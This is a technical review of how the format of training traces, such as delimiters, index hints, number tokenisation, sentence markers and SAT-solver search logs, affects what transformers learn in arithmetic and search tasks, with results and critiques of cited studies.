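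The comparison between ordinary and reversed sums exaggerates the effect of digit order, because the reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end. When Lee and colleagues added dollar signs to the ordinary sums, accuracy after 10,000 examples rose from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding the numbers with zeros instead, so that 112 + 29 = 141 became 112 + 029 = 0141, raised it to 97.74%. The reversed format was still better, at 99.97%, and needed fewer examples, but most of the gap at this training size came from the dollar signs, which carry no information about the sum. Lee and colleagues don't explain why the dollar signs help. It can't be because they fix the length of the numbers, since they don't make the numbers equally long.

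Reversed text can also hurt a pretrained model, because it conflicts with the ordinary sums the model has already seen. It also doesn't ensure that a model learns the columns in the order of the written method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports on transformers trained to add four numbers below 1,000. With reversed inputs, the models learned the highest digits first, whether the answers were in normal or reversed order. The written method needs the units first, so the models probably started with a different method.

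### Labels for digits

Even when the answer is written in reverse, the model has to find the right digits to add. In "57+68=", the 7 is four tokens before the equals sign. With 20-digit numbers, the last digit of the first number is 22 tokens before it. A model that learns these distances for short sums doesn't automatically handle longer ones.

Lee and colleagues' models never succeeded on numbers with more digits than those in training. In one example, a model trained on detailed scratchpads for three-digit numbers had to add 8465 and 3541. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351, wrote that each had three digits, and added them correctly to get 1197.

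Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, put a letter in front of each digit, a technique called *index hints*. In their reversed format, with zeros for padding and ">" in place of the equals sign, the example becomes:

a0b5c7+a0b6c8>c5b2a1

After writing "c", the model can find the earlier c's and read the digits that follow them, 7 and 8. The lookup works the same way whether there are two digits or fifty.

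Zhou and colleagues base their explanation on RASP-L, a small programming language they designed to describe what transformers can easily learn. A RASP-L program can match tokens by content and compare positions, but it can't do general arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shortcuts.

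In a copying task, models trained on up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly when every symbol in a sequence was different, so that each one identified its own position. The models failed at longer lengths when the sequences contained only two different symbols.

Without index hints, the models did no better than chance at addition when inputs were at least five tokens longer than those in training. With index hints, they could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. But random sums rarely have long chains of carries, so Zhou and colleagues also tested sums like 381 + 619 = 1000, where every column carries. Most models that wrote the answer backwards got all such 50-digit sums right once the training data included sums of more than 40 digits, while models that wrote it forwards failed. The forward models also generalised when the training data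 included more long carry chains, so writing the answer forwards makes the algorithm harder to learn but not impossible.

Later work shows that the benefit of index hints depends on how a model represents positions. Zhou and colleagues had already gotten worse results with rotary embeddings, a common position encoding. A survey table in *Position as Probability* (2025) includes a 2024 experiment in which models trained with hints on 40-digit sums solved 99% of 100-digit sums with one position encoding and none with rotary embeddings. The table also lists abacus embeddings, which put each digit's index in the position encoding instead of the text. Models using them reached 97.9% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on 20-digit sums.

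Digits with the same place value also need the same label. For decimal numbers of different lengths, *The Imitation Game* (2025) assigns letters outwards from the decimal point. In 123.45 + 67.89, the 3 and the 7 get the label "−a", and the 4 and the 8 get "a".

Reversal without labels has had mixed results. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained a Mamba model, which isn't a transformer, to write reversed answers to five-digit sums. The model was perfect at that length but generalised little or not at all. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) first trained a transformer on 2 million reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered sums one digit longer, trained on its own answers and repeated the process until it was nearly perfect up to 100 digits, without index hints or a special position encoding.

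### Where the tokeniser splits a number

All the examples so far use one token per digit. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models do the same, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The place value of a token therefore depends on how many digits the number has.

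Token size also changes what a model has to learn. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one forward pass, while a model with single-digit tokens only has to produce the 5 and can leave the 7 and 8 for later passes. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports that changing only the token size in small transformers trained on three-digit sums affected both performance and how training progressed.

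Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, changed the tokens of existing models by adding commas. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 normally split 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 into groups from the left:

830 208 0 + 352 945 6 = 118 315 36

With commas, the groups start from the right, so they line up by place value:

8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536

The tests used 90 sums, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well for GPT-3.5, so familiarity with commas can't be the main reason for the gain.

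Commas also add tokens, which might let a model do more computation. To test this, Singh and Strouse put separators between left-to-right groups, as in 830,208,0, which gave the prompt as many tokens as the right-to-left version. In another control, they added spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for the comma version. Neither control reproduced the gain, and the left-to-right separators often made accuracy worse. Extra tokens alone therefore didn't produce the benefit, which depended on where the numbers were split.

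The errors fit this explanation. On a larger set of sums, GPT-3.5 with left-to-right groups got only 8.25% right when the answer had more digits than either number. It almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example, the first groups add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the right. The first answer token can hold only 118, so the 3 goes into the next token, and the answer's groups no longer line up with those in the numbers being added.

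The models could also fix the split themselves. When the worked examples repeated the problem with commas before answering, the models did almost as well as when the problem already had commas. Examples with commas only in the answer helped less. The repeated problem is a one-step trace that contains no arithmetic and only puts the input into a more useful form.

### Marking the end of a sentence

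Reasoning models already separate their steps without special training text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits reasoning at blank lines because the models seem to produce them naturally. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites an analysis in which a blank line came before about 90% of uses of "Wait" and more than 92% of uses of "Alternatively". The paper takes this as a sign that the model chooses its next direction at a blank line. But these words usually start a new paragraph, so the figures may only reflect ordinary formatting.

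Line breaks don't always match the steps, because a sentence can run over several lines and a single line can contain several steps. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) therefore uses a language model to mark the step boundaries without changing the reasoning text.

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, tested whether marking sentence boundaries improves a model's answers. They used a separate program to find the end of each sentence and put the tag `<seg>` there. They first added the tags to the questions and worked examples in prompts. Qwen2-7B improved from 73.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 38.1% to 50.6% on DROP, a reading test. Larger models gained less. DeepSeek-V3, which has over 600 billion parameters, gained 0.3 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on DROP.

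They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on three versions of general instructions and answers, one in ordinary text, one with ten meaningless "pause" tokens, and one with sentence tags. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Ordinary text | Pause tokens | Sentence tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.5 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 30.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| DROP, reading | 48.5 | 56.0 | 54.3 |
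| MMLU, general knowledge | 59.0 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder version of MMLU | 34.3 | 35.7 | 40.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 26.9 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 56.7 | – | 62.8 |

Sentence tags beat ordinary text on every test, though only slightly on some. Pause tokens did better than sentence tags on both mathematics tests and on DROP, so part of the benefit may come simply from having extra tokens.

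The gains also depended on tags in the test questions. Without them, the model trained with tags scored 71.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the model trained on ordinary text, and 50.9% on DROP, still above that model. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the mismatch between training and test formats.

To find out what makes a good marker, researchers tried nine in prompts. Only three beat the unmarked prompt on all three tests: "seg" and "and" in angle brackets, and a row of four hash signs. The same two words without brackets often did worse than no marker, perhaps because a model can treat them as part of the text. Line breaks, full stops, the number 114 and a meaningless string had mixed effects.

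Liu and colleagues also varied where they placed the tags. Tags after every 4 or 8 tokens hurt performance, while tags after every 32 to 64 tokens, about the length of a typical sentence, worked best among the fixed spacings. Tags at sentence ends worked better still, and much better than the same number of tags in random places, which helped a little. These tests support the idea that position matters, at least in prompts.

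In *Can Separators Improve Chain-of-Thought Prompting?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) had found no such benefit when they put line breaks between the sentences of the worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompts. Accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of test and number of line breaks. Putting three line breaks after each complete example instead raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.8 points. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Liu and colleagues also got unreliable results from line breaks and marked sentences in the questions as well as in the reasoning.

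Park and colleagues' biggest gain from adding separators was 5.1 points, for GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K. They limited answers to 128 tokens in that test, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.0% without separators, compared with 89.4% for the older GPT-4. The limit may have cut off many of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, in which case the separators might have helped by making the answers shorter.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between worked examples in a prompt. Scores on MMLU moved by as much as 23% in either direction, and larger models were no more robust. The choice of character could put any of the models at the top of the ranking. Telling the model which separator to expect made the results more stable. A gain from one separator in one prompt is therefore weak evidence about delimiters in general.

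### Marking a conflict

A phase marker indicates which part of a procedure comes next, either to the model or to a program reading its output. Many reasoning models put markers around their reasoning, though the strings differ. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) kept the closing marker to tell whether a model had finished reasoning or had run out of tokens.

Search needs phase markers for failures too. In a *satisfiability* problem, or SAT, a solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names several alternatives, at least one of which must be true. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) gives a compact trace format, in which D marks a guess and BT marks backtracking. One trace begins:

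D 2 D 1 −4 3 BT D 2 D −1 −4

The solver guesses that variables 2 and 1 are true. These guesses imply that 4 is false and 3 is true, which leads to a conflict. The trace then marks the backtrack with BT, repeats the guess that 2 is true, and makes 1 false. The repeated guess shows where the search continues.

In Phua and colleagues' set-up, the model writes only its choices and the backtracking marker, and a program works out the consequences. The marker is the same whether the program goes back one decision or several, so the program has to determine which decision to return to.

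Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026), in *Project Aletheia*, used a wordier format with the marker CONFLICT. The trace describes a repeating cycle:

1. Choose a value for a variable and write the current assignment.
2. Check the clauses.
3. If a clause fails, write CONFLICT and name the clause.
4. Undo one or more recent choices, propose a new value and check again.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 traces in this format. The 496 with a correct final assignment were used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through the data, without checking the steps. A control model trained on the same traces without the conflict, the backtracking and the choices that the solver later reversed.

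On 40 new problems, the model trained on full traces wrote CONFLICT and then revised its assignment in two answers, while the control model never did. Dixit and colleagues present this as evidence that training can teach a small model to backtrack, but the evidence is very weak. If the two revisions had fallen at random among the 80 answers, both would have come from the first model about a quarter of the time. The measure also counts only answers that contain the marker CONFLICT, which the control model never saw in training, so it would miss any backtracking the control model did in other words.

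The paper doesn't report whether the full traces helped the model solve more problems, so the only improvement it shows is more frequent use of the format. Its printed example also raises doubts about the steps. The model makes x3 false because constraint 1 requires it, finds that constraint 2 fails, and then makes x3 true. As written, this breaks constraint 1. If both constraints depend only on x3, the problem has no solution.

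### Evidence from training

Most tests that vary the type or placement of markers do so in prompts. They measure how an existing model responds to a format, which depends on its pretraining data. A model trained on algorithm traces can learn to use almost any consistent marker, so the marker that works best in a prompt may not be the best one for training.

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a delimiter in training, because they put dollar signs around sums without changing the sums. Liu and colleagues also kept the text the same in their fine-tuning, but they tried only one type of marker and one placement. Neither experiment used search traces. Index hints have stronger evidence from training, but they do more than mark a boundary because they also add addresses that the model can use.

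No study here isolates the effect of a phase marker. Dixit and colleagues removed the whole failed attempt along with the word CONFLICT, so either change could explain a difference between their models. A better test would keep every failed attempt and compare how many problems three models solve, one trained with CONFLICT, one with a neutral symbol in its place and one with no marker.

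## What must be written down for the next step to follow

The text before each token in a trace has to make that token easy enough to compute in one forward pass. A delimiter can separate the steps, but it can't supply information that the next step needs.

### The one-pass condition

Let p be the problem and r_1, r_2, … the tokens of its trace. The condition is that some function F, which a network of the given size can compute in one forward pass, satisfies

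r_{t+1} = F(p, r_1, …, r_t)

at every position t and for every problem of the kind in question. Where the algorithm allows several next steps, F only has to return one of them.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with balls A, B, C, D and E under them. Someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, and the model has to give the final order.

| Rendering | Text | What the model needs for the final order |
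|---|---|---|
| Answer only | CEABD | All three swaps, applied in order within one pass |
| Whole order after each swap | AECDB, CEADB, CEABD | The previous order and one swap |
| Changes only | 2=E 5=B, 1=C 3=A, 4=B 5=D | The latest entry for each cup, wherever it is |

The second rendering meets the condition for any number of swaps, provided the model can find the next swap in the list. The third contains the same information and uses fewer tokens per swap when there are many cups, but it scatters the state across steps. Here the latest entries for the five cups are in three different steps, and in a longer log they could be hundreds of tokens apart.

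A trace can also fail because the prefix doesn't determine the next token. If a solver picks its next branch by a rule that depends on something outside the text, the model can only learn how often each choice occurs. Too large a step between lines has a similar effect, and may be one reason Patel's model learned so little from its cryptarithm traces.

### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. Their main result is

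TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time on a tape. If it can solve a yes-or-no problem in about t(n) steps on an input of length n, some transformer can solve that problem with t(n) written tokens. No transformer can do so if the problem needs much more than t(n) + log n cells of memory.

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
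|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of very shallow circuits |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a directed graph connects two points |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a directed graph connects two points |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

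Several of these limits depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory, for example that TC⁰ doesn't contain the cups problem. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which log n steps help.

In the proof that writing out steps makes transformers more powerful, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. The token records only what changed, so the tape's contents are scattered across the trace and never written out in full. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far and looks for the last time the machine was there.

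This lookup needs an exact match between two positions. Attention produces averages, so Merrill and Sabharwal use a normalisation step to convert each position into a vector. The match between positions x and y then scores

(xy + 1) / √((x² + 1)(y² + 1))

which is 1 if x equals y and less otherwise. For positions 3 and 4 the score is 0.997. For positions 100 and 101 it falls short of 1 by about five billionths, which is too small a difference for the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that precision grows with the length of the text and that attention ignores everything but the best match, however narrow its lead. Ordinary attention would have to multiply the scores by about a billion to separate the two positions.

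According to *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that written steps allow transformers to do integer arithmetic, solve linear equations and find the edit distance between two texts. Their proofs use ordinary attention to copy a value from a matching position or to average several values, and assume a clear margin between the scores of matching and non-matching positions.

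*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) took a third approach and simulated Boolean circuits, storing their wiring in the position encoding. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can then solve more problems than those in the last row of the table. However, each input length may need its own circuit, so the result doesn't give one model that works at every length.

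### Why a possible algorithm may not be learned

These theorems all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on traces finds them. For example, parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out an answer in a single pass. Yet *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points to experiments suggesting that transformers need a scratchpad for it.

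*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows the same gap in reinforcement learning, using a task at least as hard as the cups problem. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task in a constant number of steps, but a one-layer transformer can solve it by writing the steps out. According to the rest of the paper's title, training leads to this solution "only with the right data".

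The negative results are easier to apply. If no weights would let the model produce the next step from a given rendering, training cannot help, and the only remedy is to write more down.

### How long a trace has to be

Amiri and colleagues asked how few written steps can suffice, assuming hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one earlier position. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that, under the 2025 bounds for such models, parity, multiplication and finding a median each need a number of steps at least proportional to the input size n. Reachability in a graph without loops needs a number at least proportional to |E| log |V|, where E is the set of connections and V the set of points. With 1,000 points and 5,000 connections, that is about 50,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Known methods come close to all these minimums.

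Hard attention makes the bounds stricter because a head that reads one position can't count, unlike a head that can average over all positions. The bounds therefore don't apply directly to ordinary transformers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) avoids this assumption by noting that a fixed transformer run a constant number of times is still a shallow circuit. The best accuracy that any shallow circuit reaches on a task is therefore a ceiling for every model that writes a fixed amount of text, regardless of its training. A model that beats the ceiling must have written tokens that build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the input. The paper also tested open-weight reasoning models on a problem like the cups, worded in ordinary language. Without their chain of thought, the models fell back to the baseline, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the problem grew.

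These results concern growth and don't give a token count for a particular puzzle, but they suggest what a trace can leave out. A forward pass can examine many positions at once, so a trace doesn't need a separate line for each item the model checks. It does need written steps for long chains in which each result depends on the one before.

### Guessing, deducing and backtracking

Leyan Pan and colleagues built a solver on this principle for 3-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem in which each clause has at most three alternatives. It uses DPLL, a method from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. DPLL guesses the value of one variable, deduces everything that follows immediately, and backtracks when a clause fails.

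Take three variables and four clauses:

- P: not 1, or 2
- Q: not 1, or not 2, or 3
- R: not 2, or not 3
- S: 1, or 2, or 3

In the input format, a minus sign means "not" and a zero ends each clause, so the formula becomes "−1 2 0 −1 −2 3 0 −2 −3 0 1 2 3 0". A run with one backtrack looks like this:

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| D 1 | No clause forces a value, so the solver guesses that 1 is true |
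| 2 | P now holds only if 2 is true |
| 3 | Q now holds only if 3 is true |
| BT | R fails, because 2 and 3 are both true |
| −1 | The guess led to a conflict, so 1 is false |
| D 2 | No clause forces a value, so the solver guesses that 2 is true |
| −3 | R now holds only if 3 is false |
| SAT | Every clause holds |

After the second line, the solver could also have deduced −3 from R and then found that Q fails. Both versions are valid traces.

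The format meets the one-pass condition by writing out the state again after each backtrack. Everything after the latest BT is the current assignment, and the letter D marks the guesses whose opposite the solver hasn't tried yet. When there are several guesses, the solver backtracks by copying the assignment up to the last D and reversing that guess, so it also needs the previous attempt while copying.

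The sample trace in the paper's appendix breaks these rules twice. It puts a D before a reversed guess, which would make the next backtrack reverse it again. It also ends by setting variable 1 to false and declaring success, although this leaves one clause unsatisfied. These are probably typing errors, but a model trained on such text would learn invalid steps.

### Seven layers that run the procedure

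Pan and colleagues proved that a transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer can carry out this procedure. For p variables it needs about p² parameters, up to a constant factor. The weights work as follows:

1. The first three layers find the latest BT or clause boundary, the latest D and the type of the previous token.
2. The fourth layer adds up the tokens since that boundary, which gives one vector for the current assignment or clause.
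3. The fifth layer compares the assignment with all clauses at once.
4. The last layers choose a token from a priority list. The model writes SAT if every clause holds, BT if a clause has failed and a guess remains to reverse, and otherwise a copied value, a deduction or a new guess.

For each clause, the comparison in the fifth layer counts the alternatives that the assignment hasn't made false. After "D 1 2" in the example, the counts are 1 for P, 1 for Q, 1 for R and 3 for S. A count of 1 means that the remaining alternative must be true, which forces 3 through Q. After the model writes 3, the count for R drops to zero, which means a conflict. Because attention does this for every clause in parallel, the worst-case length of the trace doesn't depend on the number of clauses.

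The proof guarantees at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens for a formula with p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In practice, deduction removes most of the search. Pan and colleagues implemented the construction as a network and ran it on random formulas with 4 to 20 variables. All the traces stayed below 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables. This smaller bound still grows exponentially, and if it held for 100 variables it would allow about 205,000 tokens.

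The constructed network answered every test formula correctly. But it only handles formulas up to a fixed number of variables, because errors from ordinary attention grow with the size of the problem.

### What trained models learned from the same traces

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters on traces from a solver. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, half of which had a solution, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. To stop the models from guessing from surface statistics, they kept the ratio of clauses to variables close to 4.26, where random formulas are about equally likely to have a solution or not. One of the three kinds of formula came in pairs that differed by a single token, where only one formula in each pair had a solution.

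For formulas in the same size range as the training data, the models answered 99.1% to 100% of cases correctly, even when training and test formulas were of different kinds. Every step was legal in 86.1% to 99.4% of traces. The gap between correct answers and fully legal traces was largest for models trained on formulas with uneven use of variables and tested on the paired formulas. On formulas with 11 to 15 variables, 99.8% of their answers were right but only 86.1% of their traces were fully legal, so at least one trace in eight contained an illegal step and still led to the right answer.

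Accuracy fell sharply when the formulas had more variables than those in training. The models likely learned lookups that depended on the lengths they had seen, like the models that couldn't add longer numbers. Pan and colleagues connect the drop to their theorem, in which the size of the network depends on the number of variables, but that explanation seems incomplete. The network constructed for 20 variables also solves smaller formulas, and it is tiny compared with the trained models, which probably had enough capacity. Unfamiliar tokens weren't the problem, since the researchers shuffled the variable numbers so that all 20 appeared in training. The context was also long enough, since a formula with 20 variables has up to 352 tokens and fits with a trace of 485 in the models' 850-token context.

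### The current state or the whole history

Old attempts stay in the text of these traces even though only the current assignment matters. Phua and colleagues studied how this affects a model and found two separate problems.

In *scattered retrieval*, the model has to gather the information for one step from many places in the trace. For example, a depth-first search may leave a node for good only after it has visited all the node's children. If the trace lists only the nodes in order of visit, the model has to look up each visited child separately. If each lookup succeeds independently with probability r, all k lookups succeed with probability r^k. With r = 99.9%, the chance that all succeed is 99.6% for four children and 88% for 128. Phua and colleagues found this kind of decline on trees with a single parent.

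The remedy is to list the visited children again at every return, which Phua and colleagues call localisation. With this format, models reached near-perfect accuracy at every size up to 128 children, but the trace became much longer, growing from 455 tokens to 7,402 with 64 children. Models trained on the short format also eventually got above 99.9% at that size, but they took about 20 passes through the data to reach 99%, while models trained on the longer format took fewer than 10. A more compact alternative, a small set of learned memory tokens, worked for 64 children but got less than 2% right for 128.

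The second problem is *history entanglement*. Two searches can reach the same state by different routes, and the right decision is then the same in both. A model given the whole log may still learn to use details of the route. To test this, Phua and colleagues trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on 5,000 solver traces for formulas with 50 variables. They then compared 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. The models chose the same action in only 71.4% of pairs.

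They fix this with an attention mask. Each step of the trace begins with a block that restates the state, and the mask lets the model read only the problem and the current block. Identical blocks then produce identical decisions, as they did in every pair tested.

The table shows the percentage of formulas solved. For the first column of results, the log of earlier steps stays in the text. For the second, a program deletes the log and supplies only the problem and the current state.

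| Model and training data | Log kept | State only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 full traces | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Masked attention, 5,000 full traces | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 single steps | – | 69.3 |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 single steps | – | 93.0 |
| Small network without attention, given the state directly | – | 99.2 |

The 4.8% for ordinary attention is weak evidence by itself, because that model was never trained on late steps without the log before them. The comparison of identical states is more convincing, because only the history differed. The masked model scores low with the log kept because the old steps, though the mask hides them, still push the current block to positions beyond those in training.

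The fourth row may be the most useful in practice. An ordinary transformer does as well as the masked one if it trains on single steps, given only the problem and the state each time. A developer could therefore get the same benefit by changing the training text and clearing the context between steps. Phua and colleagues suggest this for large pretrained models but haven't tested it.

Restating the state helped only in a form the model could use directly. In the successful format, each block lists the unassigned variables and marks those whose value the clauses already force. When the researchers replaced this list with the remaining clauses, the masked model solved 4.7%. They argue that the clauses contain the same information in a less accessible form. But they label this version "25 clauses", and the formulas start with 200, so some information may have been missing. The masked model also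 solved 4.7% when the list lacked the marks. The ordinary model solved 18.2% with the unmarked list because it could still look back through the log.

Accuracy on correct prefixes can be a poor predictor of how many formulas a model will solve. An ordinary model trained with extra state information predicted steps along the solver's own traces with 99.1% accuracy, but it solved at most 2% of formulas when it ran on its own output.

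Some wrong decisions also harm the search more than others. In a separate test, Phua and colleagues gave the search a perfect detector of dead ends and then added errors to it. When the detector missed half of the dead ends, the search still solved every formula, because it found the contradictions later. When the detector's errors made the search abandon 10% of the good branches, the success rate fell to 88.6%, and at 30% it fell to 17.4%.

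The task is narrower than the one in Pan and colleagues' experiment because a program makes all the deductions. Simple hand-written rules solve all the formulas with the same help. The results are therefore better evidence about training formats than about how well transformers can search. Models can also succeed with old attempts in view, as Pan and colleagues' did, but those models had 100 times as many training traces, formulas with at most 15 variables, and logs of a few hundred tokens.

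### Traces from a solver that learns clauses

Modern SAT solvers extend DPLL with *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. After a conflict, the solver identifies which assignments caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. In the three-variable example, it would add "not 1". The learned clauses are part of the state, so a trace has to keep more information available as the search proceeds.

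Hyner, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, trained a transformer with about 9.5 million parameters to imitate a basic CDCL solver. They split each run into separate traces for three procedures:

- *Solve* chooses variables and backtracks.
- *Unit propagation* deduces forced values and detects conflicts.
- *Conflict analysis* finds the cause of a conflict and writes the new clause.

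When the model writes a command such as "read assignments", a program inserts the current values from an external store, so the model doesn't have to find them in its own earlier text. The model can read the inserted text but isn't trained to predict it. Other commands write results back to the store.

The training data had 400,000 traces of each type, from formulas with 5 to 15 variables. The table shows the percentage of traces that the model trained on all three types reproduced exactly.

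| Procedure | 5–15 variables | 16–25 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Solve | 99.6 | 87.7 |
| Unit propagation | 96.9 | 65.0 |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3 | 47.1 |

Even with exact access to the state, the model did worse on larger formulas. Its scores fell most on conflict analysis, perhaps because this procedure has to follow a chain of reasons backwards, and the chain can be longer in larger formulas. The context limit may also explain part of the decline, since traces for the larger formulas averaged 3,858 tokens and the model could process only 4,096. The scores count any difference from the solver's text as an error, so they don't measure how many formulas the model would have solved.

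Training on all three procedures together helped with Solve. A model trained only on Solve traces reproduced 84.4% of them exactly for small formulas and 64.1% for larger ones.

### Step size and rewriting the state

Restating the whole state makes each step easy to compute, but it makes the trace longer. With 100 cups and 1,000 swaps, a trace that repeats the whole order uses about 100,000 tokens, while one that lists only the changes uses about 4,000. Since a transformer's computation grows with the square of the length, the longer trace requires about 625 times as much computation.

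In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou et al., 2024), each line of a trace copies the entire tape of a Turing machine with a small change, so the model needs only the previous line to write the next. Most of each line is copied, and transformers can learn to copy strings longer than those in training. Hou and colleagues report that models trained this way handled longer additions and multiplications than those in training.

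*PENCIL* (2025) instead reduces how much text the model has to keep. The model marks a finished stretch of reasoning and its result, and a program then deletes the reasoning and keeps the result. The context stays short even when the model writes a lot in total. The result must contain everything that later steps need, because the model can't look up deleted text.

Another option is a state that shrinks by itself. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models with about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets, which represent trees. In one task, the model has to find the path to the deepest bracket. The trace removes the shallowest innermost pair again and again until only one path remains:

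([]{()[]}) → ({()[]}) → ({[]})

The answer is the remaining opening brackets, "({[". Each line contains the whole remaining problem, so the model doesn't need the earlier lines. In the other task, the model has to find the largest group of empty brackets with the same parent.

Valle and Reid held back some tree depths or group sizes from training and tested the models on those. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for strings of 32 bracket pairs, averaged over ten training runs.

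| Held back from training | Deepest path, no trace | Deepest path, trace | Largest group, no trace | Largest group, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| High values | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Low values | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

The traces worked well for values between those in training and much less well beyond them. They made the results worse for shallow trees, which have more brackets to remove and therefore need more steps than any training example. Even when each step depends only on the previous line, a model may not be able to repeat the step more times than it did in training.

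Replacing the content of the traces with dots reduced accuracy to below 10% on the deepest-path task for every choice of held-back values, so the extra tokens alone didn't help.

To make the traces more challenging, Valle and Reid also left out each line with a probability of 15%, so the model sometimes had to remove several pairs at once. With middle depths held back, accuracy on the deepest path rose from 93.4% to 98.0%, and with high depths held back, it rose from 54.7% to 66.7%. On the task with the largest group, whose traces are shorter, leaving out lines made little difference in most cases. The gain on the deepest path suggests that the smallest step isn't always the best for training. A model that has practised steps of different sizes may depend less on the exact number of lines. But omitting lines also shortens the traces, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

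## Training on the whole search or only on the solution

On one of Valle and Reid's tasks, models learned more from traces with some lines missing. Deleting every failed branch from a search log is the largest cut of this kind, and it leaves only the solution path. Anyone who trains a model on a solver's output has to decide whether to keep the failed branches.

### Reasons to show failed branches, and reasons not to

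In the puzzle with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 16, a model trained on solution paths has to find the first move, 3 + 5, in a few forward passes or guess it. A model trained on search logs can begin with 2 + 3 and keep trying until it reaches 16. This model can use trial and error instead of looking ahead, so it avoids the kind of early choice that the transformers got wrong in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task.

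Search logs also contain examples of returning from a bad choice, which solution paths never do. They don't contain examples of recovering from an arithmetic error, because a solver doesn't make arithmetic errors.

A trace of the whole search is longer than the solution alone. Training on it can also do harm, because next-token training gives a token in a dead end the same weight as a token on the solution path. The model therefore learns to visit the dead ends that the solver visited. If a program can check the answers, a model that writes short solutions can instead try several times, which may take less compute than one long search.

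### The Stream of Search result

Gandhi and colleagues trained two copies of a 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the same 500,000 Countdown problems. One learned from the twelve solvers' search logs, only 57% of which reached the target. The other learned from a correct solution path for every problem. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on logs solved 51.27% of problems and the one trained on solution paths solved 25.73%. The gap was similar for targets that neither model had seen.

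The model with fewer correct examples therefore solved twice as many problems. But the comparison favoured the model trained on logs in two ways. First, both models trained for 50,000 steps, so the model trained on logs processed far more text, because a log is much longer than a solution path. Second, a log counted as correct in the test if it contained the solution anywhere, while the other model had one short attempt.

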